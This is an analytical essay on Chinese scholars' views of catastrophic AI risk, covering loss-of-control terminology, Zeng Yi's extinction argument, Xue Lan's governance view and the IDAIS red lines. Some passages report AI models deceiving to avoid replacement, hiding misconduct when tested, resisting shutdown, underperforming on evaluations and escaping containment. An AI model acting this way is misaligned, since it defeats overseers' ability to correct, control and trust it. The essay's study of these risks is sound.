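# How Chinese governance and international-relations scholars assess catastrophic AI risk

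## Who the scholars are and what they mean by catastrophic risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence will cause harm on a very large scale through misuse, accidents, or loss of human control. Since 2023, Chinese scholars of public policy, law, ethics and international relations have publicly debated how seriously to take it. Some think advanced AI could escape human control and end human life. Others think this fear is overblown, or suspect that it serves the interests of the American companies and officials who voice it.

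The debate has a short public history. In May 2023 Chinese academics joined foreign scientists in signing a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That October President Xi Jinping introduced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which included a call to keep AI under human control. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leaders called for a system to oversee AI *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security. In February 2025 a network of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the country's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States.

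### The scholars and their institutions

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes Tsinghua University in Beijing as the intellectual centre of CnAISDA, which uses a Tsinghua address and telephone number. Tsinghua's leading public-policy scholar of AI is Xue Lan, who heads the Institute for AI International Governance and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He also chaired the science ministry committee that wrote China's ethical norms for AI.

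Tsinghua's international-relations scholars work mostly at the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), under Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Xiao Qian is its deputy director, and Dong Ting is an associate research fellow. Since October 2019 CISS has held unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. The two institutions had met 14 times by June 2026, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026).

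International-relations scholars at Peking University in Beijing, and at Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities in Shanghai, come to AI from the study of great-power rivalry, arms control and international institutions. Researchers at the Party schools, where the Communist Party trains its officials, also write on AI, and they stay closer to official doctrine. English-language accounts cover all of these people less than they cover Tsinghua's scholars, probably in part because Tsinghua's scholars meet foreigners more often. Tsinghua's prominence abroad is therefore a poor guide to how much of Chinese scholarly opinion its scholars represent.

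Lawyers take part as well. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, one senior legal scholar has argued that the central government should have the power to pause AI systems that pose existential risks. The ethicists are harder to classify. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the best known abroad, directs a centre for AI ethics and governance but also does technical research on brain-inspired AI, so anyone counting opinions has to decide whether to group him with the policy scholars or the engineers.

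AI scientists constantly appear alongside these scholars because academics have a large role in Chinese AI policy. Technology executives dominate AI policy debates in the United States, whereas in China academics fill the government's advisory bodies and officials consult them on policy (Sheehan 2024, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*). The most respected of the scientists is Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, who holds the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Yao and Xue, with others, co-wrote a 2023 paper on extreme AI risks. Both have signed statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists and governance experts agree on joint texts.

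Yao told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humanity would be "eliminated" if it did nothing. His warning is not evidence of what a professor of international relations at Fudan thinks, because the two have different training, and Yao usually asks what a machine might do while the professor usually asks what states will do about it. The scientists also disagree among themselves. Sheehan records that at the same conference Gao Wen, a computer scientist who has briefed the Party's Politburo on AI, described human-level AI as a distant possibility.

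Lists of Chinese figures alarmed about AI blur the line further. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes Zeng's warning to the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. MIRI also cites Xiao Qian's call for China and the United States to address AI's existential risks together. The statements are real and the speakers are influential, but MIRI is an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence, and it was looking for signs of concern. Such a list would leave out scholars who find the subject far-fetched. Chinese documents also often have mixed authorship. Contributors to a World Internet Conference report on AI safety include academics from Peking, Renmin and Tsinghua universities as well as staff of the AI company MiniMax and the telecoms firm ZTE.

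### Catastrophic and existential risk

Much of the discussion concerns *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and two kinds of system it may lead to. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) would be about as capable as people across most tasks, and *superintelligence* would far exceed people in nearly all tasks.

Philosophers usually keep the term *existential risk* for human extinction, or for permanent and irreversible damage to humanity's prospects. A catastrophe can be much less severe. The American experts in the dialogue with Tsinghua use numerical thresholds instead. The glossary in Brookings (2024), which has since been extended, defines a catastrophic event as one that would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment immediately unusable. An existential event would do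 the same to the world. A fifth of the world's population is about 1.6 billion people, so an event could meet the existential threshold and leave more than six billion unharmed. Many philosophers would call that a catastrophe from which humanity might recover.

The usual Chinese term for existential risk is 生存性风险 (*shengcunxing fengxian*), literally a risk to survival. Official authors often pair survival with another term. For example, TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee that writes China's AI Safety Governance Framework, refers to loss-of-control risks that threaten humanity's "survival and development" (生存发展). Adding "development" makes the phrase broader than "extinction", and it has no number attached, so a scholar who repeats it has not necessarily endorsed the claim that AI might kill everyone.

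Both sides of the dialogue know about these gaps. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that they put forward 20 risk terms and exchanged definitions of nine at a round in Munich in February 2025. Dong Ting told China Daily, a state-run newspaper, that the participants wanted both to agree on definitions and to find out why their definitions differed.

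### Loss of control

In English, *loss of control* generally means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The American glossary's similar definition covers cases in which humans cannot direct or oversee a system, for instance because its goals differ from what its makers intended, or because it can deceive people, improve itself or copy itself.

The Chinese term for loss of control is 失控 (*shikong*). Li Qiang, a military lawyer at the China University of Political Science and Law, wrote the entry on it in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). He found no established definition of AI loss of control in Chinese literature. Writers generally define control and treat whatever falls short of it as *shikong*.

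Li then distinguishes two meanings of the word. It can mean that a system stops working according to its rules or to what people intended, or that people lose their ability to steer and manage the system. Either can happen without the other. If a trading program misreads an instruction and sells the wrong shares, it has departed from its owners' intentions, but they can still switch it off. Conversely, a program could do exactly what its designers asked but run in so many copies on so many machines that nobody could stop it if they changed their minds.

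Under Li's proposed definition, an AI system is out of control if either it fails to work toward the goals people intended or people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. An ordinary malfunction can therefore count as *shikong*, and a reader who knows only the English term may imagine something far more dramatic than the Chinese author meant.

Li collects two narrower uses under the heading. In one, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) departs from its planned behaviour and causes unpredictable physical effects. In the other, which Li takes from TC260's framework, a model absorbs knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons from its training data, and terrorists then use the model to get that knowledge. An English-speaking specialist would classify this second case as misuse, because the model does what its user asks and only the knowledge is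 out of control.

For the most extreme case, Li again cites TC260. The committee does not rule out that AI might one day make a sudden leap in intelligence, acquire resources and copy itself, become self-aware, and compete with humanity for control. The American definition does not include self-awareness. This difference matters because a scholar who doubts that machines can ever be conscious has a reason to dismiss TC260's scenario but not the American one, since a system can deceive its operators or copy itself without being aware of anything.

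Li adds an analogy from international law on when a state is responsible for what an armed group does. A state has "overall control" if it pays for, trains or equips the group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. "Effective control" is a stricter test that requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. Li suggests replacing "armed group" with "AI system". A company that built an agent and set its general tasks might then have overall control of it without effective control of any single thing it did. The analogy is suggestive but limited, because lawyers designed these tests to decide who is responsible for an act, and a firm could be clearly responsible for a system that nobody can stop.

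### One word for safety and security

*Anquan* causes more confusion than any other term in the debate, because Chinese technical writers commonly use it to translate both "safety" and "security". The clearest account of the problem is *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *Anquan* Is the Same") by Zhao (2026), an engineer rather than a policy scholar. Zhao separates the two ideas by the direction of harm. Safety is about a system harming its surroundings, through a fault, a design error or a foreseeable mistake by its user, while security is about something in the surroundings, such as a hacker, harming the system. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025 to mark a change of mission, but that change can be lost in Chinese when both words are translated as *anquan*.

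Zhao uses the example of a self-driving car to show why the ambiguity matters. The car's maker claims to have dealt with every hazard it identified, but an attacker gets past the check on software updates and alters how the car perceives the road. This security breach invalidates the safety claim. Reviewers who call both matters "*anquan* problems" may ask whether the list of hazards is complete and never ask about attackers. Zhao would keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* (安保) for security. A runaway AI would be hard to classify even with this distinction, because the harm comes from the system, as in a safety failure, while the system behaves like an adversary.

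English translations of the Party's July 2024 call for AI oversight differ on whether *anquan* means "safety" or "security". The call came in the decision of the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party leadership that sets economic and social policy for several years. The Chinese text, 加强网络安全体制建设,建立人工智能安全监管制度, uses *anquan* once in each clause. The official English version, which Bit Wise's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum* sets beside the original, translates the first as "security" and the second as "safety", promising to strengthen "the cybersecurity system" and to set up oversight "to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Bloomberg (2024) translated the second clause as a plan for an "AI security supervision system". Both translations are correct, but "safety" suggests engineers checking that a model follows instructions, while "security" suggests a defence against hackers, spies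 or subversion.

Sheehan notes that the clause appears near passages on disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity, and that the Party deals with AI-generated content in a separate section. He concludes from this that the Party's leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind. But the official explanation of the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, and did not explicitly refer to runaway systems.

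Elsewhere *anquan* clearly includes political stability. China Media Project (2024), a group that studies Chinese media and political language, reported that TC260's first framework, issued in 2024, listed AI competing with humans for control alongside crime, leaks of state secrets and threats to "ideological security". Technical standards from 2025 require developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, the first of which is violating "core socialist values". China Media Project cites these standards in warning against assuming that Chinese and Western experts mean the same thing by AI safety. The warning is fair, but Sheehan's reading of the plenum can still be right, because a government can worry about both dissent and losing control of AI. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, included both concerns when he wrote,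 according to China Daily, that the revised framework of 2025 is meant to guard national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

### Five positions

Some scholars warn urgently that AI could escape control and threaten human survival, and that nobody yet knows how to prevent this. Others are calmer and see catastrophe as a risk that governments can manage with laws, testing and early warning while AI development continues. Some distrust the warnings themselves because they think talk of existential risk serves American firms and American power. Others insist that AI is a tool without purposes of its own, so the danger lies with the people who use it. Still others call AI safety a global public good, meaning that it benefits every country, no country can keep it from the others, and one country's use of it doesn't leave less for the rest. They often connect it with the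 "community with a shared future for mankind", the Chinese foreign-policy formula that countries' fates are linked and they should govern global problems jointly.

One scholar can hold several of these views. Xue Lan put his name to the 2023 paper's warning of extinction and led the drafting of a Chinese report on AI safety as a global public good. In a July 2026 interview with the Party newspaper *People's Daily*, which Pekingnology (2026) translated, he divided AI's dangers into misuse, loss of control and wider effects on society, and called loss of control the most concerning. He also praised China for legislating quickly when problems emerge and said it could actively guide AI's development. His statements there do not contradict each other, though an interview in that newspaper may not show everything a scholar privately believes.

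In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, which Tsinghua CISS carries on its website, Dong Ting (2025) argues that countries and companies compete to define AI risk in ways that suit them. In her account, American talk of existential risk from frontier models presents Silicon Valley's firms as both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. But she treats Europe the same way, arguing that its talk of ethics extends its experience in regulating data, and she lists Chinese talk of a global public good as one more framing. She regards this competition over definitions as a way for countries to learn about a technology that none of them yet understands, and does not conclude that the risks are invented.

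## The case that loss of control could threaten human survival

The most developed Chinese argument that AI could end human life comes from Zeng Yi, a brain-inspired AI researcher and ethicist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It is spread across several texts, chiefly his July 2023 briefing to the UN Security Council, a March 2024 interview and a dialogue printed in the *People's Daily* in January 2026. Zeng argues that a superintelligence would exceed people in every respect, and that nobody has a proven way to keep one safe or has given it a reason to protect people. He thinks the main method of teaching today's models to behave would probably fail on it. If it escaped control, the harm would cross borders, so no country could protect itself alone.

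### How Zeng Yi's argument developed

Zeng and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, briefed the UN Security Council at its first debate on AI on 18 July 2023. According to the record of the Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), Zeng said that the chatbots of the time seemed intelligent but understood nothing, and that it was irresponsible for them to use phrases like "I think" when there is no "I" in the model. He nevertheless told the Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near term and the long term.

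He described the near-term danger as AI that exploits human weaknesses without knowing what life, death or a human being is, and said people had not found a way to protect themselves from it. One of his examples was diplomacy, where AI negotiating for governments might amplify deception and distrust to the point of catastrophe. The long-term danger was superintelligence. He said nobody had given it any practical reason to protect humankind, and he thought a solution might take decades to find. In the text of the speech on the website of his International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), he also warns of AI "replacing" humankind, a word missing from the UN's record of that passage.

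His near-term claim is hard to defend as it stands, because he did not explain how a manipulative program could lead to everyone's death. The most likely way is through nuclear war, and he did insist that people keep the final decision on nuclear weapons. But people would still be fighting such a war, with AI as one of its causes, which is a different danger from a machine that nobody can stop.

Zeng had already stressed the speed of AI development in May 2023, when he explained to Shen (2023), a reporter for the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Daily*, why he had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause. Large models were developing so fast, he said, that a potential risk could become a real one within weeks. He thought the threat from AI was as important as climate change and might be more urgent.

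In March 2024, on the state broadcaster CGTN's *Tech Talk* (2024), he described what future AI might be by drawing a triangle with a tool, a "quasi-member" of society and an enemy at its corners. Later that month, Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published an interview in which he said a superintelligence might be so far above people that it would see them as people see ants. He added that many people believe it would compete with humans for resources and could endanger their survival. The ant comparison, which MIRI quotes and which is his best known, does not depend on malice, since a road crew can flatten an anthill without meaning the ants any harm.

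Zeng makes this argument most fully in a *People's Daily* dialogue of 9 January 2026 with Peng Fei, one of the newspaper's commentators. Zeng describes AGI as still a tool, but says superintelligence would be close to alive. It would develop its own consciousness, and people would find many of its thoughts and actions hard to understand and even harder to control.

Peng objected that earlier technological revolutions also disrupted society, but people kept the benefits and avoided most of the harm as the technology matured and governance caught up. He asked Zeng why superintelligence should be different. Zeng replied that nobody can treat it as just another tool, because it may think independently and do so better than people. He said the main risk was a failure of *alignment*, the matching of a system's goals to human values, which could lead to a loss of control. A small mismatch might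 do little harm in a weak system but could be catastrophic in a very powerful one. He added that a superintelligence would inevitably learn human misbehaviour from the vast record of it on the internet.

Zeng thinks engineers can deal well enough with privacy leaks and false information by attacking a model, repairing the weaknesses they find and testing it again, but that this cycle does not solve alignment. The usual method for alignment is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people mark the answers they prefer and training pushes the model towards similar answers. Zeng thinks this will very probably not work on a superintelligence. He does not explain why, but specialists usually give two reasons. People cannot judge work they do not understand, and a system that detects when people are judging it can give the answers they prefer and behave differently afterwards.

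### Which parts rest on evidence

Experiments support only one part of this argument. Zeng told Peng that researchers had found mainstream language models using deception to preserve themselves when they faced replacement, and hiding misconduct when they realised they were being tested. He named no studies, but the scientists and governance experts at the fourth IDAIS dialogue, held in Shanghai in July 2025, agreed that some current systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their makers' controls. The official standards committee TC260 went further in September 2026 with a revised framework that, MIRI notes, covers industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, deliberately did badly on evaluations or broke out of containment.

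These findings show that current safety methods leave gaps, but not that a much more capable system would use those gaps to kill people. Zeng extrapolates that if today's models already behave this way, a superintelligence will be worse. This assumes that the tendency grows with ability and that safety methods fail to keep pace. Nobody has tested either assumption on a superintelligence, because none exists yet. The English excerpts in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) leave out the deception research, so foreign readers get Zeng's conjectures without his main evidence.

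His claim that nobody can yet make a superintelligence safe is stronger. He repeated it in April 2026 on a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders, where he said there was neither scientific evidence for such safety nor a practical way to achieve it. A critic could refute him by producing a method, but so far nobody has. Some lack of proof is unavoidable, because nobody can test a safety method on a machine that doesn't exist. The claim puts the burden of proof on the people who want to build one.

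The other steps are more speculative. A superintelligence would by definition exceed people in every respect, but the claim that someone will build one is a forecast, and Zeng gives no date. The ant comparison is clearly weak because ants did not design people, whereas the builders of an AI choose its training and could in principle give it a reason to care about them. Zeng must therefore mean that they do not know how to do this, so the argument again depends on the missing method. In a question, Peng raised the idea that harm could cross borders, and Zeng built on it. This is a reasonable inference about software. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had told the Security Council in 2023 that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world and leave very little trace.

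Self-awareness is the most conjectural part of Zeng's argument, and he is inconsistent about it. At one point in the dialogue he says a superintelligence will develop consciousness, and at another he says it may. His warning does not depend on this assumption, since a system need not be conscious to be dangerous, but his preferred remedy might. He says that because a superintelligence may be self-aware, it is safer to hope that it will develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism than that it will obey values people have drilled into it. It is unclear how a machine with no inner life could develop these qualities.

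The strongest form of the case is therefore narrower than Zeng's own. It requires only that somebody builds a system much more capable than people, with goals slightly different from theirs, before anybody knows how to check or correct it. The system need not be conscious or malicious, and it need not arrive soon. Zeng also offers a rule for making decisions under this uncertainty, "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), a phrase common in Chinese official language for planning around the worst case. Someone who thinks the worst case has almost no chance of happening will think the rule demands too much precaution, and much of the disagreement between Zeng and calmer scholars is about how likely the worst case is.

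### Teaching a machine to care

Zeng's remedy draws on philosophy that he mostly leaves out of his newspaper interviews. In his slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, he distinguishes three views of AI, as a tool, as a partner, and as a competitor or enemy, and associates the last with most Western countries. His models for the character of a future AI are the exemplary person of Confucianism, the pure-souled person of Taoism and the Buddha. He told the Security Council that people might have to change how they treat one another, other species and the environment. He seems to think that a machine will learn how the strong should treat the weak by watching people do it. The idea is attractive, but he offers no test for whether a machine has acquired compassion or only learned to display it, and he says that current models already behave deceptively when tested.

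The Fudan University philosopher Yang Qingfeng reviews remedies proposed by others in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (2025). He reports that many find "scientist AI" too idealistic. He considers "superalignment", the attempt to align systems more intelligent than their makers, logically well founded, but it requires the weak to overcome the strong. Two other proposals would weaken the AI instead. One of these, which Yang calls controversial, would feed it synthetic data until the model's quality collapses.

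Yang proposes making "humans as ends" the supreme principle of a superintelligence. If people ordered such a system to shut down, it would shut itself down without trying to talk them out of the order or copying itself to survive. This describes safe behavior precisely enough for an engineer to test. But Yang has to assume that somebody can install the principle and be sure it will hold, and Zeng says nobody knows how to do that.

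### What Xue Lan adds

Xue Lan, a public-policy scholar at Tsinghua, focuses on why governments have not responded adequately and says little about what goes on inside machines. He set out his view on 29 April 2026 at a public meeting Sanders held on Capitol Hill about existential risk from AI and international cooperation. Xue and Zeng joined by video. Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal attended in person.

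In *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), a transcript published by Tsinghua I-AIIG, Sanders asked whether countries had come together over AI as they had over nuclear war and pandemics. Xue replied that they had tried, but not enough and not very effectively. He cited the AI summits that began in Britain in 2023, the UN's scientific panel and planned dialogue, and many regional and bilateral initiatives. He called these efforts fragmented and gave three reasons for their weakness: people cannot see the risks clearly in advance, the technology changes much faster than the rules, and rivalry between states stops the main AI powers from designing effective safeguards together.

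Xue's account fills a gap in Zeng's case. Xue told Sanders that "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe." His account implies that even if a laboratory found a reliable way to align a superintelligence, no existing institution could make every developer in every country use it, and a cautious country would still be exposed to a careless one.

Tsinghua presented the panel as a joint warning about potential existential risks, but in his published answers Xue speaks only of "AI risks". The one scenario he calls frightening is a world in which a few countries and companies own the most powerful tools and everyone else is impoverished. He has signed joint statements with stronger wording, but his panel answers give no independent reason to expect human extinction and are not evidence that he expects it.

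He therefore wants the US and Chinese governments to drop the story that their countries are racing each other, because a disruptive invention elsewhere could change who leads. He also wants them to work together where their interests coincide, on safety standards, safety technology and emergency protocols, and to help poorer countries build their own capacity.

Asked about China's domestic approach, Xue described "agile" governance, in which officials act quickly, accept that rules will have gaps, and fix them later. They work with companies instead of chasing them, and save heavy penalties for clear dangers to the public. He cited China's interim measures on generative AI as a rule written in response to a new technology, and conceded that the system still has weaknesses. This approach makes sense for harms that a society can survive and learn from, but it is poorly suited to the danger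 Zeng describes, because a rule that officials plan to fix later is little use if the first failure is irreversible.

### Brian Wong on cooperation against extinction

In *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, Brian Wong (2026), who teaches philosophy at the University of Hong Kong, takes the Sanders meeting five weeks earlier as his starting point. He uses the philosophers' definition of existential risk. To explain misalignment, he imagines a chatbot that aims to make its user happy and gets readings of the user's happiness from a sensor. The chatbot learns to flatter the user and show only agreeable opinions, which is bad for the user even though the chatbot is doing what its makers trained it to do.

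The example explains alignment well but falls far short of showing how AI could cause extinction. Wong mostly asserts the remaining steps. He writes that agents which threaten the survival of the species "can and will happen" if people fail to ensure alignment or at least prevent its worst failures. He describes agreement on this as nearly unanimous, but the Chinese debate alone shows that it is not. He also cites an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, of a 10–20% chance that AI will lead to human extinction within three decades. That figure is one scientist's judgement, not a calculated result.

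Wong proposes that the two governments set up a joint "track 1.5" committee of officials and outside experts to maintain a list of warning signs, such as power-seeking, dangerous autonomy and hostility to humans. Scientists would have safe channels for reporting red flags, especially in closed models that outsiders cannot inspect. The two countries would also track AI agents that criminals, fanatics or rogue states might use for extortion, and their universities would study existential risk together.

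The proposal on malicious agents is probably the easiest to win support for, since neither government gains from a terrorist attack on its power grid, and an official can support it without believing that AI might kill everyone. A shared list of warning signs would be harder to agree on, because tests that show how dangerous a model is also show how capable it is, which rivals have reason to hide. Wong mentions one encouraging sign. After the leaders' summit in Beijing in May, President Donald Trump said that he and Xi had discussed possibly working together on guardrails.

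### What the joint statements commit their signatories to

Signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (May 2023) agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but they do not have to say how likely extinction is, how it would happen or what anyone should do. The organisers wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts took the worst risks seriously. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories ranged from legal scholars and philosophers to the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

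IDAIS signatories have endorsed much more specific texts, though none of the five statements is binding. At the first dialogue, held near Oxford in October 2023, they called AI a possible existential risk in the coming decades. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists the measures they proposed. Developers would have to register models above a set capability level, including open-source copies, and submit to independent audits. Governments would monitor large data centres. Companies would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. If a system crossed a *red line*, a limit no AI may exceed, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately.

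The Chinese version of the Oxford statement is more alarming than the English one. The English version states the signatories' belief that AI "may pose" an existential risk, while the Chinese version uses 将 (*jiang*), "will". Anyone quoting the statement as a Chinese signatory's position should say which version they are quoting.

The signatories set out the red lines in Beijing in March 2024. According to the IDAIS account, they wanted to prohibit the development of systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. As quoted by the British technology site Silicon UK, the red line on copying and self-improvement applies only when these happen "without explicit human approval and assistance". A company whose staff approve each stage of an AI's work on its successor could therefore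 claim to comply. This now matters in practice because TC260 reported in September 2026 that AI was already showing a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement, in which each system helps to build a better one.

At their Venice meeting in September 2024, IDAIS participants dealt mainly with institutions. Their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asked states to prepare jointly for emergencies, require developers to provide safety assurances, and fund independent research on verifying those assurances. In Shanghai in July 2025, they addressed deception by AI systems. They called for rigorous testing before release, monitoring afterwards, systems that are safe by design, and red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate the checks.

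At the Royal Society in London in April 2026, the signatories wrote mostly about people attacking one another with AI. In the full text (Tsinghua AIR, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026), they forecast that within a year, on current trends, people outside government with minimal resources will gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states have had. They think some damage is now likely. They expect biological misuse to follow more slowly, and fear that AI could help far more people attempt attacks causing mass casualties.

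Their main legal proposal is that governments and developers agree on thresholds of cyber capability. A legal compact, not just a voluntary promise, would require any model that reached a threshold to be tested before release, and might require its developer to delay the release. They consider this especially important for models whose weights anyone can download, since nobody can recall those. They also say the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate. The stakes again differ between the English text, which refers to trillions of dollars and millions of lives, and the official Chinese translation, which refers to hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

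The timelines in the five statements shorten from "the coming decades" in 2023 to "the next year" in 2026, but the subject also changes. The 2026 London forecast is about misuse. It describes loss of control as a later risk, for which today's cyberattacks should serve as a warning, and does not predict that AI will escape control by 2027.

### Which policy scholars have signed

Two Chinese policy scholars, Xue and Gao Qiqi, also helped to write one of the best-known scientific papers on the subject, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which *Science* published in May 2024. Gao was then at the East China University of Political Science and Law and is now a professor of international relations and public affairs at Fudan. The Tsinghua scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin are also co-authors.

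The table lists signatories at Chinese universities and research institutes and leaves out company executives. Zeng could go in either group. The table places him with the scientists because SCAI's *Yi ZENG* (2025), a profile from a Singapore conference on AI, lists him as a professor of AI. The two Future of Life Institute texts appear by title only.

| Text | Policy scholars | AI scientists |
|---|---|---|
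| Center for AI Safety, *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) | None that MIRI names | Zeng Yi |
| IDAIS-Oxford (2023) | None | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Zhang HongJiang |
| IDAIS-Beijing (2024) | Xue Lan, Fu Ying | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Zhang HongJiang, Huang Tiejun, Wang Zhongyuan, Yang Yaodong |
| *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024, as co-authors) | Xue Lan, Gao Qiqi | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin |
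| IDAIS-Venice (2024) | Xue Lan, Fu Ying | Andrew Yao, Zeng Yi, Zhang HongJiang, Wang Zhongyuan, Yang Yaodong, He Tianxing, Lu Chaochao, Tang Jie, Yang Chao; Zhang Ya-Qin on FAR.AI's list only |
| IDAIS-Shanghai (2025) | Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Gao Qiqi | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xu Wei, He Tianxing, Lu Chaochao, Fu Jie, Pan Xudong |
| IDAIS-London (2026) | None that Tsinghua names | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin |
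| Future of Life Institute, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) | – | – |
| Future of Life Institute, *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) | – | – |

For Venice, the non-profit FAR.AI lists Zhang Ya-Qin as a signatory on its page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, but the list on the dialogues' own site does not include him. For London, Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names only Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among the Chinese participants, so there may be other Chinese signatories. Some people on the Shanghai list are hard to classify. Wei Kai and Hu Naying work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry, and Brian Tse runs Concordia AI.

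Even with these doubts, the policy column contains only three people, two of whom work at Tsinghua. Xue and Fu also hold leading positions in CnAISDA, and Singer and colleagues, in their Carnegie Endowment study, describe them as influential experts who already had strong ties to government and abroad. Their signatures show that scholars close to the state can sign warnings about loss of control, but reveal much less about the many policy scholars who were not invited to sign. A scholar's absence from a list is also weak evidence of their views. Zeng did not sign in Shanghai, but six months later he gave the *People's Daily* his most detailed warning.

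## The case that catastrophe is a risk to be governed while AI develops

Another group of Chinese policy scholars accepts that AI could cause a catastrophe, perhaps even human extinction, but doesn't see this as a reason to stop building it. They want governments to start managing the risk while the technology is still developing, with the audits, standards, emergency plans and legal liability used for other serious technological dangers. They don't treat extinction as a separate political question with its own institutions.

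The calmer scholars have a good deal in common with those who are more alarmed. *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023), published by Zeng Yi's research centre in June, presents the control of AI's dangers as a way to keep its development steady, not to hinder it, and describes even the open letter asking for a pause in those terms. The two groups differ when safety and speed conflict. Zeng told the *People's Daily* (2026) that it would be better to slow down a little and build solid foundations for safety than to rush humanity into a danger it cannot escape, whereas the calmer scholars give more weight to what would be lost by slowing down.

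### Yao Xu and Zhang Ao on present and future harm

Yao Xu and Zhang Ao of Fudan University argue in *Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that existential risk depends on somebody building AGI or superintelligence, and that serious obstacles to doing so remain. But they think an early form of this risk is already visible, and they trace most of it to "goal deviation" (目标偏差), in which a system pursues something other than what people intended. They connect this with biased algorithms and lost jobs. They place human extinction at the far end of the same scale, and say AI might bring it about partly by changing how wars are fought and by altering the environment.

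Goal deviation may explain a biased hiring program, but it doesn't explain lost jobs, because a program that replaces a thousand clerks usually does exactly what its owner wants. Learning to correct everyday harms therefore prepares a government for worse ones less directly than it would if the same fault caused both. Neither biased hiring nor job loss is existential in the philosophers' sense. Yao has continued to write about such everyday problems, discussing jobs, social governance and ethics with Qiu in *The Development and Application of AI Technology* (Yao and Qiu, 2025).

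By July 2026 Yao was treating loss of control as a more immediate possibility. Yao and colleagues (2026), in *全球人工智能治理趋势* ("Trends in Global AI Governance"), a Fudan report whose research team includes Zhang, still say that today's AI cannot learn and decide independently across different fields. But they also discuss Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, which found more than ten thousand high-risk software flaws in its first month of closed testing, faster than people could repair them. They point out that specialists have no agreed test for AGI, so the condition the 2024 argument depends on could be met without anyone being sure of it.

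The 2024 article recommends coordinating development and security, combining regulation with technical safeguards, cooperating internationally and narrowing the gap in governance between rich and poor countries. Yao and colleagues link this gap to catastrophic risk because a company can train and run its models wherever the rules are loosest, and countries may then weaken their own rules to compete. A country that cannot test models is also a weak point for its neighbours. In a podcast summarised in *Beyond the AI Race* (2026), Yao suggested that China and the United States give poorer countries safety tools and training, so that those countries don't see safety rules as one more barrier.

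This would probably do more against misuse and careless deployment than against loss of control in a leading laboratory. In the interview translated by Pekingnology, Xue Lan of Tsinghua said that perhaps only China and the United States currently have the resources to develop the largest models. If so, the most dangerous experiments will take place in the two countries with the most capacity to regulate them.

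### Balancing development and security

The central idea of this position is 统筹发展和安全, "coordinating development and security", a phrase that official AI documents also use. Its clearest statement in English is Yao's *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* (2025), an article for the state magazine *Beijing Review*. Yao reasons that risks could get out of control if innovation runs ahead of governance, and that bad governance could stifle innovation. He proposes "full-cycle governance". Developers would consider security from the first stages of research and design, regulators would supervise risky uses more closely than harmless ones, and monitoring and emergency response would continue for as long as a system was running.

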